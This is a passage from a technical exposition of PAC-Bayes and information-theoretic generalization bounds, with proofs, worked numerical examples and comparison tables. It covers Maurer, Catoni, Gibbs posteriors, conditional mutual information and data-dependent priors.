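In Maurer's form, the theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, every distribution Q satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(E_Q[r]\,\|\,E_Q[R]\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

The proof has three steps.

1. **An exponential moment under the prior.** Fix θ and let the loss be 0 or 1, so that the number of errors is binomial. In the average of $e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(r(\theta)\|R(\theta))}$ over data sets, the unknown R(θ) cancels, leaving
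$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\Big(\frac kn\Big)^{k}\Big(1-\frac kn\Big)^{n-k}.$$
Each term is a binomial probability and so at most 1, which limits the sum to n + 1, the value in Langford and Seeger's version. Maurer showed that 2√n is enough (for n of at least 8) and that losses between 0 and 1 obey the same limit. Since P does not depend on the data, the order of averaging does not matter, and the average over data sets of $E_P[e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(r\|R)}]$ is also at most 2√n.

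2. **Markov's inequality.** A non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the data satisfy $E_P[e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(r\|R)}] \le 2\sqrt n/\delta$.

3. **Change of measure.** For any such data set, apply the variational inequality with φ(θ) = n kl(r(θ)‖R(θ)). For every Q, $n\,E_Q[\mathrm{kl}(r\|R)]$ is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ). Because kl is convex, the divergence between the average losses is no larger than the average divergence, and the theorem follows.

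Only the second step is probabilistic, and it concerns a single number, the average under the prior. The third step is a deterministic inequality that holds for all Q at once. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives this as the reason that change of measure can replace the union bound for uncountable sets. The first step is the one that requires a prior fixed in advance, since the two averages could not validly be exchanged if P depended on the data. Priors built from data therefore need a modified argument.

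Pinsker's inequality gives kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², which turns the theorem into a more readable but looser bound:

$$E_Q[R] \le E_Q[r] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Both forms are still commonly used. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) starts from them, and *Bound to Disagree* (2026) gives the square-root form for any bounded loss and multiplies the margin by a constant that accounts for the loss's range.

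### A worked example

Let n = 1,000, δ = 0.05, the average empirical loss be 0.10 and KL(Q‖P) be 5 nats. The confidence term is ln(2√1000/0.05) = 7.14, so the right-hand side of the theorem is (5 + 7.14)/1000 = 0.0121. The square-root form gives a bound of 0.10 + √(0.0121/2) = 0.178. The sharper form gives 0.153, found by solving kl(0.10‖p) = 0.0121 numerically for p above 0.10.

| Bound | Nats added to the KL divergence | Upper limit on the loss |
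|---|---|---|
| McAllester, 1999 | 28.3 | 0.229 |
| Square-root form with Maurer's term | 7.14 | 0.178 |
| Langford–Seeger | 9.90 | 0.160 |
| Seeger–Maurer | 7.14 | 0.153 |

The Langford–Seeger bound is tighter than the square-root form even though its logarithmic term is larger. Pinsker's inequality allows for a variance of 0.25, that of a fair coin, but a 0–1 loss with mean 0.1 has a variance of only 0.09. The difference is largest when the posterior makes no errors on the data. In this case kl(0‖p) = −ln(1 − p), and the upper limit is 0.012, compared with 0.078 for the square-root form. The limit then falls like 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor, instead of 1/√n.

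*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* relaxes the theorem to a form that shows both regimes and needs no numerical solving. If c is the right-hand side of the theorem and r is the average empirical loss, the loss on new data is at most r + c + √(2rc). In the example, this gives 0.161.

### What the analyst pays for

The theorem includes a term KL(Q‖P)/n, here 0.005, for moving from the prior to the posterior. The confidence term does not depend on Q and enters only once, however many posteriors the analyst tries before choosing one. Tightening δ from 0.05 to 0.001 adds ln 50 = 3.9 nats and raises the limit from 0.153 to 0.162. Doubling the KL divergence to 10 nats instead raises it from 0.153 to 0.164.

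With few observations, the confidence term dominates. In the running example, with 24 observations and a divergence of 1.63 nats, the square-root margin for a loss between 0 and 1 is 0.38, and most of it comes from the confidence term of 5.28 nats. The KL divergence usually grows as more data narrow the posterior, but slowly. With 2,400 observations and the same posterior mean, it would be 3.89 nats, so the divergence per observation would fall from 0.068 to 0.0016 nats.

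The proof does not use Bayes' rule, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that the prior and posterior need not be linked by it. The bound is valid even if the prior poorly describes the analyst's beliefs or the world, since a bad prior only makes the KL divergence larger. The paper also notes that applying the same invertible transformation to both distributions leaves the divergence unchanged, so replacing a variance parameter with its logarithm, for example, does not change the bound.

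The bound applies to the average loss over draws of θ from Q. If Q puts all its mass on a single θ and the prior is continuous, the KL divergence is infinite and the bound is vacuous. Another version applies to a single random draw from Q, and uses the log density ratio at the drawn θ in place of its average, the KL divergence. If the loss is convex in the prediction, the bound also applies to the forecast that averages predictions over Q, because that forecast's loss is no larger than the average loss.

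For large models, the KL divergence can be so large that the bound is useless. For example, if a classifier has a million weights, each +1 or −1, and a uniform prior, a posterior that puts all its probability on one setting of the weights has a KL divergence of 693,000 nats from the prior. With 10,000 observations, the square-root margin is then about 5.9, although the loss cannot exceed 1. A posterior spread over many good settings has a much smaller divergence. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used normal posteriors to obtain bounds between 0.16 and 0.22 for neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. The actual loss was about 0.03, so the bounds were informative but loose.

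### Catoni's linear bound and the Gibbs posterior

The Seeger–Maurer bound is awkward to minimise over Q, because the analyst has to solve an equation to evaluate it. Catoni's approach gives up a little tightness for a bound that is linear in the loss and the KL divergence. Choose a number β > 0 before seeing the data. For a loss of 0 or 1, the average of $e^{-\beta\,\text{loss}}$ on one observation is exactly 1 − (1 − e^{−β})R(θ), which is at most exp(−(1 − e^{−β})R(θ)). Over n independent observations, then,

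$$E_{\text{data}}\Big[e^{\,n(1-e^{-\beta})R(\theta)\,-\,n\beta\, r(\theta)}\Big] \le 1.$$

This replaces the first step of the earlier proof. Markov's inequality and change of measure work as before, and with probability at least 1 − δ every Q satisfies

$$E_Q[R] \le \frac{1}{1-e^{-\beta}}\left\{\beta\,E_Q[r] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right\}.$$

The logarithm does not contain 2√n. In the worked example, β = 0.37 gives 0.145, better than the Seeger–Maurer value of 0.153. But β = 0.1 gives 0.189 and β = 1 gives 0.171, and the analyst has to choose β before seeing the data. Banerjee and Montúfar (2021), in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds*, identify two published bounds that are wrong because they optimise β afterwards without adding a penalty for the choice. The analyst can validly choose among ten values listed beforehand by replacing δ with δ/10. This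 adds 2.3 nats, and with the values 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.0 the best bound is 0.153.

The match with the Seeger–Maurer bound in this example is a coincidence of rounding, but the two approaches are closely related. Applying the variational formula to a variable with two outcomes gives

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) = \sup_{\beta}\big\{-\ln\!\big(1-(1-e^{-\beta})p\big) - \beta q\big\}.$$

Without its last simplification, Catoni's derivation ends with the expression in braces, with the average losses for q and p. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* uses this to show that the Seeger–Maurer bound equals the best of Catoni's unsimplified bounds over all β, with ln(2√n/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). In exchange for the extra ln(2√n), the Seeger–Maurer bound doesn't require choosing β.

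For a fixed β, the part of the linear bound that depends on Q is nβE_Q[r] + KL(Q‖P). Zellner's problem has the same form, with nβr(θ) in place of the negative log-likelihood. By the identity behind the variational formula, the unique minimiser is the Gibbs posterior,

$$Q_\beta(d\theta) = \frac{e^{-n\beta\, r(\theta)}\,P(d\theta)}{E_P[e^{-n\beta\, r}]}.$$

In a small example, n = 1,000, β = 0.4, δ = 0.05 and the prior is uniform on 100 rules. One rule made 100 errors on the data and the other 99 made 110 each.

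| Distribution over the rules | Average empirical loss | KL from the prior | Upper limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mass on the best rule | 0.1000 | 4.61 | 0.144 |
| Uniform | 0.1099 | 0 | 0.142 |
| Gibbs posterior | 0.1064 | 0.99 | 0.141 |

The Gibbs posterior gives the best rule a probability of 0.36. Ten errors in a thousand are weak evidence, and putting all the mass on that rule would raise the KL term by more than it would lower the empirical loss term. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, β is the power to which tempering raises the likelihood, but this loss is often unbounded, and the bound then needs other assumptions.

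Because the Gibbs posterior minimises the bound on every data set, it also does well compared with the best distribution in hindsight. The simplest statement uses Hoeffding's inequality in place of the exact calculation, which gives the margin β/8 + (KL + ln(1/δ))/(nβ). If one averages over data sets, the confidence term drops out:

$$E_{\text{data}}\,E_{Q_\beta}[R] \le \inf_Q\Big\{E_Q[R] + \frac{\beta}{8} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}{n\beta}\Big\}.$$

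This is an oracle inequality, since its right-hand side involves the unknown R. The analyst cannot evaluate that side, but the inequality bounds how much the analyst loses by not knowing the best rule. For 100 rules, a uniform prior and 1,000 observations, the best β keeps the loss of the Gibbs posterior at most 0.048 above that of the best rule.

### Bounds that hold at every sample size

All these bounds fix n in advance. An analyst who recomputes the bound as data arrive, and stops when it looks good enough, is choosing n after seeing the data. A union bound over all sample sizes can correct for this. If the bound at size n may fail with probability 6δ/(π²n²), these probabilities add up to δ. At n = 1,000 this adds 14.3 nats, more than the KL divergence and confidence term together, and raises the Seeger–Maurer limit from 0.153 to 0.183.

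A better answer changes only the second step of the proof. Consider the product, over the observations so far, of

$$\frac{e^{-\beta\,\text{loss}}}{1-(1-e^{-\beta})R(\theta)}.$$

For a loss of 0 or 1, each factor has mean 1, so the product is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. Averaging over the prior preserves this. Ville's inequality applies to any non-negative supermartingale, a process whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. If the process starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Markov's inequality gives the same limit for one time only. Replacing it with Ville's inequality makes Catoni's linear bound hold for all n and all Q simultaneously, with the same right-hand side.

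The remaining difficulty is that the best β changes with the sample size. The value 0.37 was nearly ideal at n = 1,000. If the KL divergence and empirical loss stayed the same up to n = 100,000, it would give a limit of 0.120, whereas a β chosen for that size would give 0.104. Ben Chugg, Hongjian Wang and Aaditya Ramdas treat the problem in general in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023). Besides supermartingales, they use processes that have a similar structure when time runs backwards, from large samples to small ones, such as the kl divergence between the empirical and expected loss. For such processes they obtain a bound that is valid at every sample size t but looser by a constant factor and a term of order ln ln t. They also obtain one that holds from a preset size n onwards and is as tight as the original at n. With the Seeger–Maurer bound, 0.0121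 therefore remains a valid right-hand side at every later sample size, although it does not shrink as more data arrive.

*Information on trajectories* (2026) derives an identity for whole paths of a random process and recovers the recipe of Chugg and his co-authors as the special case of exponential supermartingales. In *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds*, Koolen, Pérez-Ortiz and Lardy (2025) extend Ville's inequality to thresholds that rise over time and processes that can go below zero, as long as they stay above a given decreasing curve. They also give a process for which their bound is exact.

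### Losses without an upper limit

Squared error and negative log-likelihood can be arbitrarily large, and then the first step of the proof may fail. An inequality due to Tong Zhang, on which Banerjee and Montúfar build their account, separates the information cost from the assumption about the loss. For β > 0, define

$$M_\beta(\theta) = -\frac1\beta \ln E\big[e^{-\beta\,\text{loss}(\theta)}\big],$$

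where the average is over one new observation. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

$$E_Q[M_\beta] \le E_Q[r] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n\beta}.$$

This does not require the loss to be bounded. M_β never exceeds the expected loss R, because the exponential gives little weight to large losses, so the analyst still has to bound R − M_β. The tails of the loss matter only in this last step.

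| Assumption about the loss at θ | Upper limit on R − M_β |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | β/8 |
| Sub-Gaussian with parameter σ² | βσ²/2 |
| Sub-gamma with parameters σ² and c (heavier, exponential tails) | βσ²/(2(1 − cβ)), for β < 1/c |
| Non-negative, with average square at most m₂ | βm₂/2 |
| Non-negative, with average p-th power at most m_p, for 1 < p ≤ 2 | β^(p−1) m_p |

The rows for non-negative losses follow from the inequalities $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$ and $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^p$ for x ≥ 0. They require weak assumptions because the bound has to guard only against an empirical loss that is too low. One huge value can push an average of non-negative numbers far above its expectation, but the average rarely falls far below it. With m₂ = 1 and the worked example's values of the KL divergence, n and δ, the best β gives a margin of 0.126.

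*A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization* (2026) uses the same asymmetry. For non-negative losses with a finite p-th moment, it bounds the expected loss of every candidate in a class, using the ordinary empirical average even when the variance is infinite. As δ shrinks, the margin grows only as (ln(1/δ))^((p−1)/p). The bound involves no prior and depends instead on the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its members can fit random signs. It therefore includes the complexity of the whole class even if the candidates that best fit the data were plausible from the start.

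Losses that can take either sign need a different technique. Maxime Haddouche and Benjamin Guedj apply Ville's inequality to a supermartingale found by Bernard Bercu and Abderrahmen Touati in 2008 to obtain a bound for unbounded losses that holds at all sample sizes. The technique subtracts a multiple of the observed square inside the exponential, using an inequality such as $e^{x - x^2/6} \le 1 + x + x^2/3$, which holds for every real x. A single enormous observation then cannot make the exponential average huge, and a finite second moment is enough. However, the bound contains both the observed squares and the true second moment, so the analyst must know the second moment or an upper bound on it.

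Truncation is the other main approach. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* splits a non-negative loss at a threshold T. The part below T is bounded, so a Seeger–Maurer type of bound applies to it, with a complexity charge proportional to T. The part above T contributes at most m_p/T^(p−1) to the expected loss, since a loss above T is at most its p-th power divided by T^(p−1). A higher threshold makes the charge larger and the tail smaller. Balancing them gives a term of order

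$$m_p^{1/p}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}\right)^{(p-1)/p}.$$

For p = 2 this falls like 1/√n, and for p = 1.5 only like n^(−1/3), so ten times the data reduces it by a factor of 2.2. For large p the rate approaches 1/n. But the bounds with faster rates multiply the empirical loss by a factor greater than 1, so they are useful when the posterior fits the data closely and much less so when a substantial loss remains. For p up to 2, the elementary inequalities in the table achieve the same rate without truncation if the analyst fixes β in advance.

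The monograph also shows how to avoid fixing β in advance. The best β depends on the data only through the KL divergence. The method divides the possible values of the divergence into intervals of length one, uses the best β for each interval, and allows the k-th interval a failure probability proportional to 1/k². Applied to the Hoeffding version in the worked example, this gives 0.177, about the same as the square-root form. The method also works for unbounded losses, which have no ready-made counterpart of the square-root form. It keeps the logarithmic dependence on 1/δ, unlike some bounds for heavy tails based on the chi-squared divergence.

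The assumptions in the table must hold over the relevant values of θ, which can be a serious restriction. In the running example, with squared error as the loss, the average of the squared loss is 3 + 6d² + d⁴ when θ is a distance d from the true mean, so no single m₂ covers every θ. Zhang's inequality requires only the average of m₂ under the posterior, which is 3.24 if the true mean is 1. But the analyst does not know the true mean, so the bound is valid but the analyst cannot calculate its value.

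*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) instead gives each candidate its own limit on the loss. Suppose the observations lie between −B and B, the loss is squared error and the prior is N(0, 1). For large |θ| the loss varies over a range of 4B|θ|, so the first step of the proof requires the prior average of exp(2nβ²B²θ²) to be finite, which holds only if β is below 1/(2B√n). The prior's tails limit the choice of β even if the posterior puts almost no mass there.

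Two papers from September 2026 use truncation outside the standard setting. One of them, *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Learning Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Time-Invariant State-Space Systems*, concerns a dynamical system with sub-Gaussian noise, whose successive outputs are dependent. Its proof truncates the noise that drives the system instead of the loss, which reduces the exponential moments to the case of bounded noise.

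*Robust dimension-free estimation of simple random tensors* (2026) uses PAC-Bayes only as a proof technique for estimation from heavy-tailed data, where it must control an error in all directions v at once. The standard smoothing argument assigns each unit vector v the posterior N(v, γ²I) and uses the prior N(0, γ²I), so the KL divergence is 1/(2γ²) for every v, in any dimension. A smaller γ smooths less but increases the KL divergence. The paper sets 1/γ² to the effective rank of the data's covariance matrix. This rank is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction, and it can be far smaller than the number of coordinates.

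## Mutual information and the choice of the reference distribution, from 2006

The prior P affects the size of a PAC-Bayes bound through KL(Q‖P), where Q is the posterior. For a single data set, this term is smallest when the prior equals the posterior, which the analyst cannot know in advance. A different prior minimises the average of KL(Q‖P) over data sets, and the minimum is the mutual information between the data and a parameter value drawn from the posterior.

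### The prior with the smallest average cost

Write Q_S for the posterior computed from data set S, and Q̄ for the average of Q_S over data sets. Q̄ is the distribution of θ when one collects a fresh data set, computes the posterior and draws θ from it. For any prior P,

$$E_S\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|P) = E_S\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|\bar Q) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar Q\|P).$$

The log ratio ln(dQ_S/dP) equals ln(dQ_S/dQ̄) + ln(dQ̄/dP), where Q̄ is the posterior averaged over the data. The second term depends only on θ, which has distribution Q̄ after averaging over the data, so its average is KL(Q̄‖P). Only this term involves P, and it is zero when P = Q̄, so the averaged posterior is the prior that minimizes the expected divergence E_S[KL(Q_S‖P)]. The average of the first term is the mutual information I(S;θ), which is also the KL divergence between the joint distribution of S and θ and the product of their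 marginal distributions. It is zero if the distribution of θ does not depend on the data.

In the running example, suppose the true mean is 1. Over data sets of 24 observations, the posterior mean has average 0.96 and variance 0.0384. Adding the posterior variance of 0.04 gives Q̄ = N(0.96, 0.0784). The posterior's average KL divergence from the prior N(0, 1) is ½ ln 25 = 1.61 nats, of which 0.34 nats are mutual information. The other 1.27 nats come from using N(0, 1) instead of Q̄ as the reference distribution.

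The figure of 1.61 is also a mutual information in the setting where the true mean is itself drawn at random from N(0, 1). The averaged posterior then equals the prior, and one posterior draw carries 1.61 nats of information about the data. Of these, 1.27 nats are about the true mean, which is the same for every sample from that source. The other 0.34 nats are about the random errors in this particular sample, and only these can cause overfitting.

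### A bound on the average gap

Zhang's inequality for unbounded losses, which he published in 2006, follows from a more general statement that also gives bounds on averages. With M_β defined as before,

$$E_S \exp\Big\{n\beta\,E_{Q_S}[M_\beta - r] - \mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|P)\Big\} \le 1.$$

Banerjee and Montúfar use the fact that the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponential. The average of the expression in braces is then at most zero, and the confidence term ln(1/δ) disappears. For a loss that is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ², the earlier limit on R − M_β, with P = Q̄ and the best β, gives

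$$E_S\,E_{Q_S}[R - r] \le \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\, I(S;\theta)}{n}}.$$

Here the analyst may optimise β without paying for a union bound, because nothing on the right-hand side depends on the observed data.

*Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) gave a more direct proof, which compares the joint distribution of S and θ with the product distribution, in which θ is independent of S. Under the product distribution, R(θ) − r(θ) has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ²/n, because it is an average of n independent terms. Under the joint distribution, its mean is the average generalisation gap. The sub-Gaussian inequality from the variational formula then bounds this gap in both directions, with I(S;θ) as the divergence.

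For a loss between 0 and 1, σ is ½ and the bound is √(I/(2n)). With 24 observations, the bound is 0.18 when I is 1.61 nats and 0.084 when I is 0.34 nats, the value for a fixed true mean.

Xu and Raginsky extended work by Daniel Russo and James Zou, who in 2016 studied the bias that arises when an analyst examines many quantities in one data set and reports the most striking one. Russo and Zou considered finitely many candidates and used the mutual information between the candidates' empirical losses and the analyst's choice. This quantity is at most I(S;θ) but is often harder to compute.

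The bound is close to exact for the million rules that guess labels at random. The index of the rule with the fewest errors is equally likely to be any of the million, so its entropy is ln 10⁶ = 13.8 nats. With 1,000 observations, the bound is 0.083 and the actual gap is about 0.08.

### The exact gap of a Gibbs posterior

Xu and Raginsky also looked for the algorithm that minimises the average empirical loss plus 1/γ times the mutual information I(S;θ). Since computing I(S;θ) requires the unknown distribution of the data, they replaced it with an upper bound, the average KL divergence from a prior chosen by the analyst. The minimiser is then the Gibbs posterior with nβ = γ.

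For this posterior no inequality is necessary. Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, proved that

$$E_S\,E_{Q_S}[R-r] = \frac{I(S;\theta) + L(S;\theta)}{\gamma},$$

where L, the lautum information ("mutual" spelled backwards), is the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, from the product distribution to the joint one. The sum I + L equals the average of ln Q_S(θ) under the joint distribution minus its average under the product. The logarithm of the Gibbs density is the log prior, minus γr(θ), minus a constant that depends only on S. The log prior and the constant have the same average under both distributions and cancel, which leaves γ times the gap.

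The identity applies to the running example, with squared error as the loss and γ = 12. The mutual information is 0.34 nats and the lautum information is 0.62 nats. Their sum is 0.96, and dividing it by 12 gives 0.08, the gap found for this example at the start. The identity also holds for unbounded losses and dependent observations, but only for Gibbs posteriors.

### When the information is infinite

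If the analyst reports the posterior mean instead of a posterior draw, the gap hardly changes, but the mutual information becomes infinite, because a deterministic function of continuous data has a different exact value for almost every data set. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, attribute the problem to the infinite information in a single observation from a continuous distribution. The bound is infinite even for an algorithm that hardly overfits, such as one that outputs one observation and ignores the rest.

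Their remedy changes the question from how much of the data one could reconstruct to how well one could recognise it. It is a thought experiment in three steps:

1. Draw 2n observations and arrange them in n pairs.
2. For each pair, toss a fair coin to decide which observation goes into the data set. The other one stays unused.
3. Measure the information that the output carries about the coin tosses, for someone who can see all 2n observations.

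This is the conditional mutual information, or CMI. Each toss contains ln 2 nats, so the CMI is at most n ln 2. An algorithm that outputs k of its observations and nothing else has a CMI of k ln 2. For a loss between 0 and 1, the average gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{CMI}}{n}}.$$

The proof applies the sub-Gaussian inequality to the coin tosses. The difference between the losses on the two members of a pair lies between −1 and 1, so the constant is larger than in Xu and Raginsky's bound. The CMI never exceeds the mutual information, but the larger constant can still make the CMI bound looser. Once the CMI exceeds n/2, the bound is above 1 and therefore useless.

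Threshold rules, which label a number x as positive if x is at least t, show what the conditional version gains. Suppose some threshold generated the labels, and the algorithm sets t to the smallest positive example in the data. With continuous data, the mutual information is infinite. But someone who sees all 2n observations knows that t is one of them (or that there were no positive examples), so the CMI is at most ln(2n + 1). With n = 1,000, that limit is 7.6 nats and the bound is 0.12.

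This rule makes no errors on its data, so sharper bounds apply. Steinke and Zakynthinou show that the expected loss is at most twice the empirical loss plus 3 CMI/n, which is 0.023 here. When the empirical loss is zero, Hellström and Durisi (2022), in *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI*, reduce the factor 3 to 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44, which gives 0.011.

The same reasoning extends to any class with a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. This dimension is 1 for thresholds. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that, for every class of VC dimension d, some minimiser of the empirical loss has a CMI of at most d ln n + 2. They do not prove this for every minimiser. If several rules fit the data equally well, a contrived algorithm could encode the data in its choice among them.

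Two refinements reduce the information term further. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, measure the information between the output and one observation at a time, and average √(2σ²I(θ;Z_i)) over the observations Z_i. This average can be finite even when the information about the whole data set is infinite. Hellström and Durisi, following a suggestion of Steinke and Zakynthinou, count only the information that the losses on the 2n observations carry about the coin tosses, because the output affects the gap only through those losses.

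The table shows these bounds for the running example with a true mean of 1. The loss is 1 if an observation is more than 1 away from θ and 0 otherwise.

| Information cost | Bound on the average gap, posterior draw | Bound on the average gap, posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| Average KL from N(0, 1) | 0.183 | infinite |
| Mutual information | 0.084 | infinite |
| CMI | at most 0.167 | 1.18 |
| CMI of the losses | at most 0.167 | at most 0.617 |
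| Information in single observations | 0.072 | 0.103 |
| Actual gap | 0.019 | 0.019 |

Conditioning alone does not give a useful bound for the posterior mean. Given the 48 observations, almost every choice of 24 has a different sum, so the posterior mean determines all the coin tosses and the CMI reaches its maximum of 24 ln 2. The losses carry less information, at most ln 97 = 4.6 nats. Each observation's loss changes at two points as θ moves along the line, so the 48 losses can form at most 97 patterns. The single-observation bound is the tightest for both outputs, though it is still several times the actual gap.

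### Average guarantees and guarantees for one data set

A bound on the average gap does not rule out rare, large failures. Steinke and Zakynthinou describe an algorithm that usually outputs a fixed rule but, with probability p, outputs one that has memorised the data. With p = 0.01, the CMI is about 0.007n nats and the bound on the average gap is 0.12 for every n, yet one run in a hundred overfits completely. In general, a CMI bound cannot guarantee a failure probability below about CMI/n. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel in the average.

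One can turn an average guarantee into one that holds with probability 1 − δ, at a price. Xu and Raginsky prove that the gap is at most α with this probability if

$$n \ge \frac{8\sigma^2}{\alpha^2}\left(\frac{I(S;\theta)}{\delta} + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right).$$

For a loss between 0 and 1, I = 5 nats, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this requires about 20,700 observations. A parameter fixed in advance would need only 184. A PAC-Bayes bound of the square-root form would need about 600 if the KL divergence for the observed data were 5 nats. The difference arises because mutual information is an average over data sets. The KL divergence on one of them can be twenty times the average with probability up to 0.05, so a guarantee based on the average must allow for that. A PAC-Bayes bound uses the KL divergence for the observed data instead, and becomes large if that divergence is large.

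Hellström and Durisi (2020), in *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density*, derive average bounds, PAC-Bayes bounds and bounds for a single posterior draw from one exponential inequality. They also show that if the t-th moment of the KL divergence over data sets is finite, Markov's inequality gives a factor of δ^(−1/t) in place of 1/δ. For δ = 0.05 and t = 4, the factor is 2.1 instead of 20. Bounds based on measures such as maximal leakage, which control the largest density ratios, depend only logarithmically on δ.

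### Reference distributions that use the data

The ideal reference Q̄ depends on the unknown distribution of the data, so the analyst cannot compute it. Several methods approximate it better than a prior chosen without any data, but each has its own drawback.

Sample splitting is the simplest method. The analyst uses m observations to build the prior and evaluates the empirical loss on the other n − m. The prior does not depend on these remaining observations, so the PAC-Bayes proof applies unchanged, and the posterior may use all n observations. However, the denominator in the bound falls from n to n − m. In the running example, the posterior after 12 observations has variance 1/13. Using it as the prior reduces the average KL divergence of the final posterior from 1.61 to 0.33 nats. But the square-root margin at δ = 0.05 rises from 0.38 to 0.47, because the confidence term is divided by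 12 instead of 24. With ten independent parameters of this kind, the KL term would dominate, and splitting would reduce the margin from 0.67 to 0.58.

Xu and Raginsky use data splitting for another purpose, to reduce an infinite class of classification rules to a finite list. They use the first half of the data to select one rule for each way the class can label those points. They then choose the rule on this list that performs best on the second half. The second half contributes at most V ln(n/2 + 1) of information to this choice, where V is the VC dimension of the class.

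A prior may also depend on the distribution of the data, which is legitimate as long as it does not depend on the sample. The analyst need not know such a prior, only a bound on the KL divergence from it. Catoni's monograph develops localised priors, which concentrate on parameters with a small expected loss. Take P_loc proportional to $e^{-\gamma R(\theta)}P$, and let Q_S be the Gibbs posterior, proportional to $e^{-\gamma r(\theta)}P$. The normalising constants cancel in

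$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|P_{loc}) + \mathrm{KL}(P_{loc}\|Q_S) = \gamma\big\{E_{Q_S}[R-r] - E_{P_{loc}}[R-r]\big\}.$$

Averaged over data sets, the last term is zero, because P_loc does not depend on the data. The average KL divergence from P_loc is thus at most γ times the average gap. For losses between 0 and 1, the gap is in turn at most √(KL/(2n)), with KL standing for that average. Combining the two inequalities gives

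$$E_S\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|P_{loc}) \le \frac{\gamma^2}{2n}, \qquad E_S\,E_{Q_S}[R-r] \le \frac{\gamma}{2n}.$$

With n = 1,000 and γ = 100, the divergence is at most 5 nats and the gap at most 0.05, for any original prior and any number of model parameters. The gap bound is small only when γ is well below n. At γ = n, it is 0.5 regardless of the amount of data.

Dziugaite and Roy proposed in 2018 to learn the prior from the same data under differential privacy. An ε-differentially private procedure adds randomness so that replacing one observation changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The prior can then depend only weakly on the sample. In their bound this dependence adds

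$$\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(4/\delta)}{2}}$$

nats to the KL divergence. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 2 nats at ε = 0.01 and 65 nats at ε = 0.1. The analyst has to weigh that charge against the fit of the prior, since stronger privacy requires more noise.

In 2020, Omar Rivasplata and colleagues went further and allowed any data-dependent reference distribution, or kernel. The first step of the PAC-Bayes proof then fails, so the bound contains ln ξ, where ξ is the average of $e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(r\|R)}$ over data sets and draws from the kernel. The analyst has to bound ξ separately. For example, suppose the kernel and the posterior both put all their mass on the luckiest of the million guessing rules. The KL divergence is then zero, but the general upper limit on ln ξ is ln 10⁶ + ln(2√n), the same penalty as in a union bound. The method helps only when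 some feature of the problem keeps ξ small.

### Problems in which every accurate answer is expensive

A better reference distribution cannot help if the mutual information is too large. Several authors have constructed learning problems that are easy by other standards but for which information bounds fail.

Thresholds were the earliest case. As Steinke and Zakynthinou report, Raef Bassily and colleagues proved in 2018 that any algorithm that always outputs a threshold consistent with its data must, for some distribution, have mutual information of at least order (ln ln N)/n², where N is the number of possible data points. This lower bound grows extremely slowly with N, but without limit. Roi Livni and Shay Moran extended the result in 2020 to algorithms with any kind of output and to PAC-Bayes bounds. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) states their theorem: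 for every algorithm there is a distribution, with labels that some rule in the class fits perfectly, for which either the expected loss exceeds ¼ or the KL divergence is arbitrarily large. This holds for every prior, even one that depends on the distribution.

Livni and Moran use Ramsey's theorem to rule out all schemes for saving information by rounding, such as choosing the shortest decimal that separates the positive from the negative examples. By the theorem, any sufficiently large set of possible data points contains a large subset on which an algorithm's behaviour depends almost entirely on the order of the observations and not on their values, so rounding has no effect there.

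This objection does not apply to the conditional bounds, since a threshold learner has a CMI of at most ln(2n + 1). *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, by Peter Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, extends the idea to PAC-Bayes bounds for general VC classes, with a prior that depends on the 2n observations but not on the coin tosses.

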